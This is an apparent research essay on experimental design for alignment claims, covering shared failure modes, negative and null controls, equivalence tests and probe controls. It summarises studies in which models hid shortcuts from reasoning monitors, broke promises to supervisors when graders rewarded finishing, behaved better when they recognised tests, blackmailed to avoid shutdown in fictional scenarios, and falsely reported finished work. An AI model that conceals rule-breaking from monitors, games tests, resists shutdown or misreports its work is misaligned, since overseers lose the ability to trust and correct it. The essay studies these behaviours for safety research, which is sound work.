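Statements of scope are more useful when developers use a common list. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026; first posted October 2025) compares seven alignment techniques against seven "failure modes", which are conditions under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing, not kinds of misbehaviour. One condition is deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to share its developers' goals, for example so that they will deploy it. In this selection from the paper's table, "yes" means the technique is vulnerable to the condition.

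| Technique | Developers won't pay the cost of safety | Extreme or sudden gains in ability | Deceptive alignment emerges early | AI systems collude | Alignment training generalises dangerously |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback (people rate the model's answers) | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI feedback (another model rates them by written principles) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate (models argue before a human judge) | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
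| Representation engineering (altering internal patterns linked to concepts such as honesty) | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI (a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals) | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No |
| Iterated amplification (a person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, then trains a stronger one on the results) | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |

Dung and Mai filled in the table by reasoning from published work and ran no tests of their own. For example, they argue that collusion between AI systems can't undermine human feedback because only people give the ratings. Their text and table don't always match. They write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but the table marks it as prone to neither. In the text, they count extreme gains in ability as a failure mode for Scientist AI, but the table has a question mark. They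 describe the analysis as exploratory and the list as incomplete, so the table's entries are best read as hypotheses. A developer could turn one into a registered forecast by specifying a test that creates the condition.

Shared vulnerabilities matter because developers increasingly rely on several safeguards at once. Dung and Mai imagine ten techniques, each with a 10% chance of failing, and a disaster that happens only if all ten fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of disaster is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the techniques always fail together, the chance is 10%, the same as with one technique.

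Even a modest overlap removes most of the benefit. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a condition that defeats all ten techniques, and that otherwise they fail independently, at a rate that keeps each technique's total at 10%. That rate is about 5.3%, because 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 ≈ 0.10. The chance that all ten fail is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053¹⁰ ≈ 5%

A single technique that failed 1% of the time would be safer than this stack of ten. When developers publish only success rates, nobody can tell from them whether the stack fails one time in ten billion or one time in twenty.

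The table doesn't give these probabilities, because "yes" covers any chance that isn't negligible, but it can help researchers choose which combinations to investigate. Dung and Mai favour research on combining debate with representation engineering, because dangerous generalisation is the only condition on the list that applies to both. That reasoning holds only if the two techniques can work together, which nobody has shown.

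### When one cause produces several failures

Different failures can share a cause. In emergent misalignment, for example, one narrow kind of training causes many failures. If two failures share a cause, a method that removes it should reduce both, and a forecast that one will stay the same contradicts the proposed mechanism. The failure that developers expect not to change should therefore have a different cause, as far as anyone can tell. Otherwise, the pattern of results will be little evidence about the mechanism.

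Researchers often disagree about which failures to group together. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) cites evidence that agreement and praise are separable inside language models. But it argues that open praise and subtler affirmation, such as accepting a user's framing of a problem, come from a single tendency to flatter. On this view, a prediction that praise will fall while subtle affirmation stays the same would probably be wrong. Developers should state which grouping they assume when they register a forecast, even if they haven't settled the question.

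### When researchers split a category afterwards

Suppose a team predicts that its method will halve sycophancy, from 30% of test conversations to 15%, but the rate falls only to 29%. The team then splits the category and finds that agreement with false claims fell from 20% to 10%, while undeserved praise rose from 10% to 19%, with no conversation containing both. It then announces that its method halves sycophantic agreement.

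The team's finding may be real, since there is independent evidence that agreement and praise are different behaviours. But failure types can nearly always be divided further. *Sycophantic Praise* separates praise of the person, the process and the outcome, and Dongmei Zhang found eleven subtypes of false report. If a useless method is tested on eleven independent subtypes at the 5% level, it has about a 43% chance of appearing to work on at least one.

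Forbidding such divisions would prevent researchers from learning from their results. They can instead report the outcome for the category they registered, label the division as exploratory, and register a forecast about the new categories for a fresh test. In the invented case, they would first report that the forecast failed and that undeserved praise nearly doubled.

### When a method converts one failure into another

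A method can also reduce the failure under test by turning it into one that the test doesn't detect. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small Google training run that didn't contribute to any production model. A penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The paper gives this as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

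According to Google's safety report on the model, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), features of the model's solutions that are associated with shortcuts also became 26% more common during the run, and discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without access to the written reasoning.

If those features track the actual number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start of the run there were about 126 by the end, and the number taken silently rose from about 11 to 46. A team that had forecast "less talk of shortcuts" would have been right even though the underlying failure got worse.

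The comparison run is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in open discussion. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the 26% rise, because models often find more shortcuts as training goes on, and the quoted passage doesn't give the equivalent figure for the comparison run. The concealment fits a general argument in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026), which shows that when a monitor misses some violations, training can favour breaking the rules undetected over following them.

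Developers can guard against this by forecasting total failures as well as visible ones. For a penalty on shortcuts, they would measure shortcuts in the solutions as well as in the model's reasoning. For the error-reporting training, they would check that the model hasn't replaced false claims with vague reports that omit the failed steps.

### Failures that nobody has named

A critic could still object that the most dangerous failures may be ones nobody has thought of. Before researchers discovered emergent misalignment, no developer would have thought to forecast it. A list might even do harm if developers improve the listed behaviours and readers mistake good results on every item for safety.

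A paper can't list unknown failures, but it can state that its claims don't cover failures it doesn't list. *AlcaTRAz* does something similar for known threats by excluding attacks that bypass the prompt, such as further training of the model. A general disclaimer is less informative than a specific exclusion, because it takes no effort to write and would soon appear in every paper. It still prevents developers from arguing that readers should have known the limits of the claim.

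Developers can also search directly for unlisted failures. OpenAI's registered hypothesis about ChatGPT covered any new kind of misaligned behaviour above a stated rate, so behaviour that wasn't on the company's list could disprove it. Such a search finds only behaviour that the reviewers recognise as misaligned, and it would miss rare or well-hidden failures.

A claim about causes can cover more failures than either approach. If error-reporting training works by making a model consult its own log, it should also reduce kinds of misreporting that nobody has catalogued. No one can check this until somebody identifies one. But if a mechanism is registered in enough detail in 2026, other researchers could work out what it implies about a failure discovered in 2027 and test that prediction on the original model, if it is still available.

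## Testing a mechanism by its pattern of effects

The developers in the error-reporting example tried to distinguish their mechanism from rival ones by predicting that one failure would stay the same. Epidemiologists, evaluators of public programmes and neuropsychologists have long reasoned this way, and have learned where the reasoning can fail.

### Outcomes that should stay the same

By the early 2000s, many studies had found that older people who received a flu vaccine were much less likely to die during the flu season than those who didn't. These studies hadn't assigned the vaccine at random, so the vaccinated people might already have been healthier. In *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* (2006), Jackson, Jackson and Nelson tested this possibility with records of 72,527 people aged 65 and over. A flu vaccine can prevent deaths only while flu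 is circulating, so they compared vaccinated and unvaccinated people before the season as well as during it.

Vaccinated people had a 44% lower risk of death than unvaccinated people during flu season, and a 61% lower risk before it, when the vaccine had almost nothing to protect against. Jackson and colleagues concluded that healthier people had been more likely to get vaccinated, and that this bias was large enough to explain the whole apparent benefit during the season. The vaccine may still have worked, but these comparisons couldn't show how well.

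Epidemiologists call an outcome like death before the season a negative-control outcome. Marc Lipsitch and colleagues set out the general method in 2010. The treatment must be unable to affect the control outcome, while the suspected bias must affect it in much the same way as the outcome of interest. In the error-reporting example, correctly forecasting that the model's arithmetic won't change would be little evidence against general caution or test recognition, because they probably wouldn't change it either. Agreement with users' false statements is a better control outcome because both would probably reduce it. *Negative controls and how to use them* advises researchers to define the source and expected direction of the bias in advance.

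A treatment may also affect the control outcome even though researchers assumed it couldn't. *Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias* describes a dispute over this in the flu research. Some researchers suggested that flu circulates in the months around the official season, so the vaccine could have prevented some of the deaths in those months. Others reanalysed one of the databases with a technique that imitates random assignment, and the off-season effect disappeared, which supports the bias explanation. *Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness in the Elderly Based on Administrative Databases*, a study of about 140,000 older people in Manitoba, also found that the vaccine looked more effective before the season than during it. The usual statistical remedy, adjusting for age, illness and other differences, didn't help and made the apparent benefit larger.

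A flat control outcome can also mislead because, as *Negative controls* points out, opposing biases can cancel each other. For example, training might make a model more cautious, and so less likely to repeat a user's false claim, but also more eager to please, and so more likely to repeat it. If the two effects were about equal, agreement would stay at 30% and the developers' forecast would come true by accident.

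Evaluators of public programmes choose similar outcomes. After Britain introduced roadside breath tests in October 1967, road deaths and serious injuries fell, but safer cars or better weather could have caused the fall. In a 1970 study, Ross, Campbell and Glass compared weekend nights, when people drove home from pubs, with commuting hours, when the pubs were closed. Casualties fell steeply on weekend nights and changed little in commuting hours, as expected if the breath tests had deterred drunk drivers. Economists and political scientists call such checks placebo tests, although *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* notes that they don't agree on an exact definition.

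### When two patients are better than one

In neuropsychology, a patient who fails one test and passes another may have lost a specific ability, or the failed test may just be harder. After brain surgery, Henry Molaison, known as H.M., could repeat a short list of digits almost normally but could not form lasting memories of new events. That might only have meant that lasting memory is easier to damage. But in 1969, Warrington and Shallice described a patient, K.F., who could repeat only about two digits but formed lasting memories normally. Because each patient failed the task that the other passed, a difference in difficulty alone can't explain both results. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation.

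An alignment team could also use a second training method to check that its tests can detect a change. If agreement with false statements stays at 30% after error-reporting training, the test of agreement may be too insensitive to detect the effect of any training. The team could therefore train a copy of the model to contradict mistaken users. If agreement falls to 15% in that copy while false claims of finished work stay at 20%, both tests can detect a change, and the two failures can vary separately.

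A double dissociation can occur even when the two failures don't come from separate parts of a network. In 1995, David Plaut damaged an artificial neural network that had learned to read words and had no separate parts for concrete and abstract ones. Some damage impaired its reading of concrete words more, and other damage impaired its reading of abstract words more. The pattern is therefore better evidence for a forecast about behaviour than for a claim about how the network is organised.

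### Putting numbers on three explanations

A short calculation shows how much evidence a predicted non-effect can add. Suppose exactly one of three explanations for the error-reporting results is true, and readers consider them equally likely before the test. One is the claimed mechanism, that the model learned to consult its own log and report it truthfully. The others are general caution and test recognition.

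Suppose the developers report only that the average failure rate across the two tests improved. The claimed mechanism gives this result a probability of 0.8, and each rival gives it 0.7. Because the explanations started level, the mechanism's new probability is its share of the total:

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.7 + 0.7) ≈ 36%

It began at 33%, so the better average tells readers almost nothing about why the method worked.

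Now suppose the developers report the full pattern they predicted, in which false claims fall by half and agreement doesn't change. The mechanism gives this a probability of only 0.6, since even a correct explanation could be wrong about the size of the fall. General caution gives it 0.1, because a more cautious model would usually agree with fewer false statements as well. Test recognition gives it 0.05, because the model would have to recognise one test and miss the other. The mechanism's probability becomes

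0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1 + 0.05) = 80%

The full pattern was harder for the mechanism to produce than a better average, but it was much harder still for the rivals.

All these probabilities are invented, and in a real case critics would dispute them. The answer moves a good deal when they do.

| What a critic might change | Probability of the mechanism after the full pattern |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
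| The mechanism gives the pattern a probability of 0.3, not 0.6 | 67% |
| General caution gives it 0.3, because cautious models often still give way to users | 63% |
| An unlisted fourth explanation starts level with the others and gives it 0.3 | 57% |
| Both rivals give it 0.3 | 50% |
| The mechanism starts at 10% and each rival at 45% | 47% |

Suppose the mechanism and each rival explanation start out equally likely, and the observed pattern has a probability of 0.6 if the mechanism is right. The mechanism is then more likely than not as long as the pattern's probabilities under the rivals add up to less than 0.6. The hardest rival to argue about is the unlisted explanation, because nobody can estimate what an unknown cause would do.

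The same calculation shows how much a failed forecast lowers the mechanism's probability. Suppose both failure rates fall, and that this result has a probability of 0.1 under the mechanism, 0.5 under general caution and 0.6 under test recognition. The mechanism's probability then drops to 8%.

Anyone who chooses these probabilities after seeing the results can reach almost any conclusion. Developers should write down what each rival explanation implies before the test, and ideally ask a sceptic to do the same. A sceptic who has already said that general caution would probably reduce agreement can't easily explain away a result that shows no change.

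### Showing that nothing changed

Developers can't confirm a predicted non-effect just by failing to find a change. Suppose they test the model on 100 conversations before training and 100 after, and agreement falls from 30% to 20%. The standard test gives a p-value of about 0.10, which isn't significant at the 5% level, so a careless team could report that agreement had stayed the same. But the 95% confidence interval runs from a rise of 2 points to a fall of 22, so the data are compatible both with no change and with the loss of more than two-thirds of the agreement. Small studies produce such results more often than large ones, so a team that hopes to find no change has a reason to run a small study.

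Equivalence testing puts the burden of proof on the team that claims no change. The team first chooses a margin, the largest change it would regard as negligible, here 5 percentage points. It then tests each of two hypotheses at the 5% level, that agreement fell by at least 5 points and that it rose by at least 5 points. If it rejects both, it may claim that any change was smaller than the margin. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for the change to lie entirely between −5 and +5 points.

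This takes many more cases than detecting a large fall. If the cases are independent, the true rate stays at 30%, and the team wants a 90% chance of confirming it (90% power), the number of cases for each version of the model is

2 × 0.3 × 0.7 × (1.645 + 1.645)² / 0.05² ≈ 1,820

To detect a fall in false claims from 20% to 10% with the same power, using an ordinary two-sided test, the team needs only

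(0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9) × (1.96 + 1.28)² / 0.1² ≈ 260

Confirming that the rate does not change therefore takes seven times as many cases. With 1,820 cases per version, the 90% interval extends about 2.5 points either way, so the measured change must be smaller than 2.5 points. The hypothetical forecast originally counted any measured rate from 25% to 35% as no change, but that range was too wide.

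Halving the margin to 2.5 points would raise the number of cases needed to about 7,300 per version. A small real effect also makes equivalence harder to confirm. If the training actually lowered agreement from 30% to 28%, the team would need about 3,900 cases per version to have a 90% chance of showing that the change was under 5 points.

Test conversations are rarely independent, since researchers often reword the same question many times. If each question appears in ten versions and the answers to those versions have a correlation of 0.2, a standard correction multiplies the required number of conversations by 2.8, to about 5,100. Giving both models the same questions can reduce that number, because differences in difficulty largely cancel out. More conversations won't help with variation between training runs, so if two runs of the same method would produce noticeably different models,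 the developers have to repeat the training.

### Checking the step in between

A pattern of results tests a mechanism indirectly, through its effects. A manipulation check measures whether the method changed the intermediate variable it was meant to change, as when drug developers confirm that a drug has reached its target in the body.

Verubecestat was an experimental Alzheimer's drug that blocked an enzyme involved in making amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. It lowered amyloid in patients' spinal fluid by more than 60%, but in a large trial published in 2018, patients who took it declined no more slowly than those who took a placebo. The spinal fluid measurements made it unlikely that the drug had failed because too little of it reached the brain, so the researchers could conclude that lowering amyloid in this way did not help patients at that stage of the disease.

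The claimed mechanism in the error-reporting example also has an intermediate step, in which the model is supposed to consult its log. The developers could give the model pairs of logs that are identical except that one contains a failed step, then check whether its report changes accordingly. Suppose the report changes in 50% of pairs before the training and 90% afterwards. If false claims also fall, both results support the mechanism. If they don't, the model has learned to use its log, but something else is causing the false claims. If false claims fall but the report still changes in only 50% of pairs, something other than log use probably reduced them. If neither rate changes, the training failed to teach the skill, and the idea that using the log reduces false claims remains untested.

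A successful check doesn't prove that the intermediate step caused the improvement, because the same training could have produced both separately. It is also one more test that the model might recognise.

### Pleasing users or pleasing the grader

A model that tries to please its users may behave exactly like one that tries to get high scores from its grader, the automated process that rates its outputs in training. Their behavior differs only when the grader rewards something other than what users want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two explanations by giving models false beliefs about what the grader rewards and what users want.

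They took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of synthetic documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred one coding style and users who preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies the same tasks and calculated

gap = share of code in the style when the grader prefers it − share when the users prefer it

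A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. An earlier version failed because the documents described only one party's preference. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a style, reasoned that the leadership must endorse the law, and adopted the style. Describing two parties with conflicting preferences removes this ambiguity.

The researchers applied the method to four snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They paired four parties (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law) in all six combinations. Across 14 coding tests, the average gap in favour of the grader grew during training in all three pairings that included it, while the gaps in the other three pairings changed little. If later snapshots had only learned the documents better or become more obedient to everyone, those gaps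 would probably have grown too.

The team found a similar change in honesty. In one task, a model promises a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needs it to finish. The late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. An early snapshot broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

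Højmark and colleagues hypothesised that sensitivity to the grader would increase during training and that the late snapshot would show the larger gap in honesty. They present the flat pairings as a finding, not a prediction. They also revised their documents and training recipe extensively to get reliable results, so readers can't tell how much freedom they had. Their experiment with two models from the research organisation Redwood Research comes closer to an advance test. Redwood had separately trained these models, which cheated on coding tests, and Højmark and colleagues expected them to side with the grader more than the originals did. Using documents and settings they had already chosen, they found that for one coding style the average gap rose from 33 to 86 points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

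The researchers checked the method on models trained to please a known party, and it mostly identified the right party. The exception was a model trained to please users, which appeared to favor the grader slightly on three of four tests. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model rather than a fault in the method. They may be right, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result.

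*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports trying the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning. The effect did not replicate. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the documents may not have worked on Olmo. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model would be ambiguous in this way, because models could often recall the planted beliefs when questioned but failed to use them during tasks. A manipulation check during the coding tasks would help distinguish these explanations.

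### Changing the rival explanation directly

Researchers can sometimes test a rival explanation by manipulating the cause it proposes, instead of relying on a pattern of effects to rule it out. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues trained o3 to reason about written rules against covert behaviour, such as secretly breaking a restriction. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across 26 kinds of test that differed from the training. That result alone doesn't show whether the model accepted the rules or became better at noticing tests.

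The researchers altered the model's written reasoning to make it more or less aware that it was being tested. Covert actions became rarer when they raised this awareness and more common when they lowered it. They concluded that test recognition might explain part of the improvement. They had said beforehand that any evaluation of such training should check for test recognition, which is weaker than predicting the size of its effect.

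This is stronger evidence about test recognition than seeing no change in an unrelated failure, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the behaviour changed too. Its weakness is that a model may respond differently to edited reasoning than to its own.

### Learning the test or learning the principle

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigates why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional scenarios, for example to avoid a shutdown. It considers three possible causes. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have accidentally encouraged blackmail. Training for other abilities might have generalised badly. Or the safety training might have included too few situations where the model acts on its own, so the model fell back on what it had learned about AI characters from its initial training text.

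They now think the gap in safety training was largely responsible, partly because models kept improving during further reinforcement learning, when the other explanations would have led them to expect the reverse. But that experiment used only training environments aimed at harmlessness, so it is weak evidence about whether training for other abilities had caused the problem. More specific evidence comes from a related test, in which Claude misbehaved more when the scenario gave it another name. This fits the idea that safety training had attached good behaviour to a character called Claude.

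The comparison of training datasets is more informative. The team first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios similar to the tests, in which the assistant always behaved well. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant's answers also included ethical reasoning, misbehaviour fell to about 3%. The team also tried a quite different dataset, in which a user faces a dilemma and the assistant gives advice. This dataset had only 3 million tokens (the pieces of words that models process), but training on it gave test results as good as training on 85 million tokens of the test-like scenarios.

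On those tests, the two datasets look equally good. But on a broader automated audit, the model trained on advice did best, while training on the test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour. Learning only how to handle the test scenarios would explain why the test-like data didn't help on the audit, but not why the model trained on advice did best.

Kutasov and colleagues call these results surprising, so they evidently didn't predict them. Afterwards they hypothesised that the advice worked because it taught ethical reasoning. They therefore expected that documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, would help too. A large set of such documents, combined with stories about well-behaved AI systems, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. They derived this prediction from an explanation, but published it together with the result.

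The team also names a failure that it doesn't believe its methods would prevent, which is a model learning to exploit its scoring in environments that encourage this. The team reports no test of this prediction, but it would make a good registered forecast, because a general improvement in Claude's behaviour should reduce such exploitation too.

### An average that hid opposite effects

Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, studied models that silently change what a document says when they summarise it. Their dataset contains 940 pairs of documents. Both documents in a pair have the same structure, but one makes a claim that models tend to believe and the other contradicts it. The main measure is

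gap = share of faithful summaries when the model agrees − share when it disagrees

To test whether safety training was responsible, the researchers trained models with and without the safety examples. After the final stage they examined, the gap was 21.8 points with the examples and 20.2 points without them. From these averages alone, safety training would seem to have hardly mattered.

When the researchers removed the safety examples, faithfulness improved by 7.5 points on safety-related topics but became slightly worse on factual and mathematical topics. On subjective topics, the gap stayed close to zero with or without those examples.

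The researchers had reason to expect the result on subjective topics. They included those topics as a control because a model without a firm belief should have nothing to defend. But they explain the decline on factual topics after reporting it, so their suggestion that models with less safety training rely more on their own knowledge needs a new test.

Removing the safety examples cut the models' average score on safety tests from 80.1 to 48.4, a useful check that the manipulation worked. Their capability score also fell, from 64.3 to 59.1, so the models differed in more than safety. Zahraei and colleagues call safety training a primary driver of unfaithful summaries on safety topics. The 7.5-point improvement supports the view that it contributes, but more than nine-tenths of the overall gap remained without any safety examples, so most of the gap must have another source.

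### Deriving forecasts from a theory

The expectations in these studies came mostly from verbal reasoning. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tries to make such reasoning quantitative. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. One prediction is that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis.

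A team could test the theory by training two copies of a model with the same computing budget, one on ten kinds of task and the other on a thousand. If the theory is right, the second copy should show more reward-seeking and fewer tricks that work in only one environment, because it gets less practice at each trick. A general increase in ability wouldn't obviously produce both changes.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, to a similar question. In words, the equation is

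change in the average trait = effect of selection + effect of transmission

Selection makes outputs with a trait more common if they earn more reward. Transmission is a change in how strongly the same output shows the trait. In one experiment, researchers measured features at a model's twelfth layer and trained only the later layers. The same text therefore always produced the same measurement, and any change had to come from selection.

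The equation then implies that a feature correlated with reward will increase, one correlated with failure will decrease, and a neutral one will barely change. The researchers tracked features of all three kinds over 20 steps of training on math problems and report that the equation accurately accounted for the changes.

The general Price equation is an accounting identity that holds for any change. It becomes a testable theory only when researchers add an assumption about what selects the outputs, which here is reward. Its forecasts hold only while the correlations last. In this experiment, the features levelled off early while the model's accuracy kept improving, so extrapolating the initial trend over the whole run would have given a wrong forecast.

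### Methods that improve everything

A developer might object that the best alignment methods should work broadly, so it makes no sense to reward a method for leaving some failures unfixed. Some evidence suggests that broad methods are possible. OpenAI trained a model on realistic conversations designed to exercise traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction, and reported evidence that such training can make models safer more generally. Kutasov and colleagues preferred the advice dataset because its benefits spread further.

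The objection is right that a broad improvement is no reason to reject a method. The flat line matters only for testing the explanation. A developer who has the wrong explanation for a broad improvement won't know where the improvement will stop.

A broad mechanism can still make predictions that its rivals don't share, but not all of its predictions will set it apart. Suppose the developers claim that their training makes the model more honest in general, and forecast that both failures will fall. The probability of this result is 0.6 under general honesty, 0.5 under general caution and 0.6 under test recognition. If the three explanations start out equally likely, a successful forecast raises the probability of the honesty explanation only from 33% to 35%, so readers learn almost nothing from it.

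The developers could also predict that when the model has finished its work, it will say so as often as before. A model that was only being cautious would make fewer of these correct claims. Suppose the probability of seeing the complete pattern is 0.5 under honesty, 0.05 under caution and 0.5 under test recognition. If the pattern appears, the probability of caution drops to about 5%, while the other two explanations stand at about 48% each. A test the model can recognise is unlikely to distinguish between those two, so the developers would need records of real use or an experiment like the one by Schoen and colleagues.

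Some methods may change a model so thoroughly that nobody can name a relevant failure they should leave unchanged. Requiring their developers to predict no change somewhere would only encourage trivial forecasts, such as the one about arithmetic. A better test of the explanation would be to compare the method with training that leaves out the supposed active ingredient.

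## Control conditions that leave out the claimed mechanism

A null control is training that copies a method but omits its supposed active ingredient. It serves the same purpose as the sugar pill in a drug trial. Patients who take the pill get the same appointments and attention as those who take the drug, so if the drug group recovers faster, the drug is the likely reason. Further training of almost any kind changes a language model, so developers who compare the trained model only with the original can't separate that general change from the effect of their method. Null controls are comparison groups, unlike the negative-control outcomes in the flu research, which are measurements the treatment shouldn't affect.

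### Four comparisons for one method

The developers of the hypothetical error-reporting training could first compare the trained model with an untreated baseline, the model before training, to see whether anything changed. In 20% of runs, the baseline falsely reports that it has finished its work.

For a null control, the developers could give another copy of the model the same amount of training on reports of the same length and style that admit no failures. They should use only tasks in which every step succeeded, because rewarding such reports when steps had failed would teach the copy to hide failures.

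A matched control shares stated features with the method but differs in one chosen respect. For example, the developers could train a copy of the model on the same tasks with failed steps, but reward hedged wording whether or not the report identifies the failed step. If general caution explains the improvement, this copy should improve too.

A positive control is a condition that should certainly produce the effect, so it shows whether the test can detect that effect. For example, the developers could rewrite some of the model's reports by hand so that they admit every failure, then check that the test counts fewer false claims.

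The table gives some possible rates of false claims, all invented.

| Untreated baseline | Null control | Hedging control | Error-reporting training | Likeliest reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 10% | Rewarding specific admissions made the difference |
| 20% | 10% | 10% | 10% | Any further training on such tasks would have worked as well |
| 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% | General caution is enough to explain the improvement |
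| 20% | 30% | 20% | 20% | The null control made the model worse, and the method did nothing |

To estimate what the ingredient contributed, the developers subtract:

effect of the ingredient = false claims under the null control − false claims under the method

The developers still need the baseline, even though it doesn't appear in this formula. The formula gives 10 points in both the top and bottom rows, but in the bottom row the method achieved nothing.

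Adding a control also requires a larger experiment. If false claims fall from 20% to 10% with the method and to 17% with the null control, the ingredient accounts for only 7 of the 10 points. Detecting a difference between 17% and 10% with 90% power takes about 500 runs per version, compared with 260 for a difference between 20% and 10%.

### Explanations of networks that had learned nothing

Two studies of interpretability tools, which researchers use to find out what happens inside a neural network, showed how misleading results can be without a null control. One examined saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture most relevant to a network's decision. Researchers had often judged these maps by whether they looked sensible.

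In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This erased what the network had learned about birds, so a map explaining why it classified an image as a bird should have changed completely. Maps made with plain gradients and GradCAM did change, but those made with Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed the same however much of the network the researchers randomised.

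Some methods gave mixed results. With integrated gradients, the outline of the bird remained visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers. But the correlation between the signed values in the old and new maps fell to zero almost immediately, which someone looking only at the pictures would have missed.

The team also trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could learn only by memorising each example. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten zero as relevant to the network's answer. An edge detector, a simple filter that uses neither a trained network nor training data, produced strikingly similar pictures. Failing such a test is strong evidence against a tool, but passing is weaker evidence for it because a map can change when the weights do and still misdescribe the trained network.

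The other study was about probes. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a language model's internal activity. If it succeeds, the model may represent grammar, or the probe may have learned the task by itself. To distinguish these, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, assigned every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45 that the real task used. The tags meant nothing, so a probe could get them right only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang defined

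selectivity = accuracy on the real tags − accuracy on the random tags

A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26 points. The linear probe's success is therefore much better evidence about the language model, even though the two probes were about equally accurate on the real tags. The control also affected a comparison between two layers of the model. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26).

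Later researchers found faults in this control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task always gives a word the same tag, whereas in real language a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) repeated a control task on a language model with random weights, and accuracy dropped substantially. The control was supposed to measure only the probe, so replacing the model should have made little difference. The drop suggests that the control was partly measuring the model too.

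Researchers now sometimes use several controls, each aimed at a different shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which of a model's internal states would succeed on a task. Some positions in the sequence had higher success rates than others, so a probe could score well just by identifying a state's position. One control gave all the states at a position the same random label. The other shuffled the real labels within each position, which preserved that position's success rate. All 50 of the main probes beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 AUC in one model and 0.263 in another.

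One random control may also be unrepresentative, and a team that makes only one draw can't tell whether it is typical. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) compared a random-label control with a random-direction control and found that they differed more in spread than in average.

Sparse autoencoders have the same problem as saliency maps. These tools break a model's internal activity into many features, which researchers then try to name. Recent work has found that they can produce plausible-looking features even from networks with random weights, as can probes and some causal analyses. The features they find in trained models may still be real, but their plausibility is little evidence that the models learned them. A developer who uses such a tool as a manipulation check therefore needs a control for the check itself. For example, if a probe seems to show that error-reporting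 training taught a model to represent which of its steps failed, the developer should test how well the same probe does when the records of failure are shuffled.

### Rewards decided at random

When developers use reinforcement learning to improve a model's mathematics, they normally reward correct answers. In 2025, Shao and colleagues assigned the rewards at random. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a standard set of problems, by 21.4 points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, so random rewards produced almost three-quarters of that gain without any information about which answers were right.

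With random rewards, models from the Llama and OLMo 2 families improved little or got worse. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment with Qwen and Llama models and found the same difference. It also found that the official chat template, the standard formatting around a prompt, substantially lowered the Qwen model's score before training. Some of the Qwen model's apparent improvement may therefore have been recovery from an unsuitable format.

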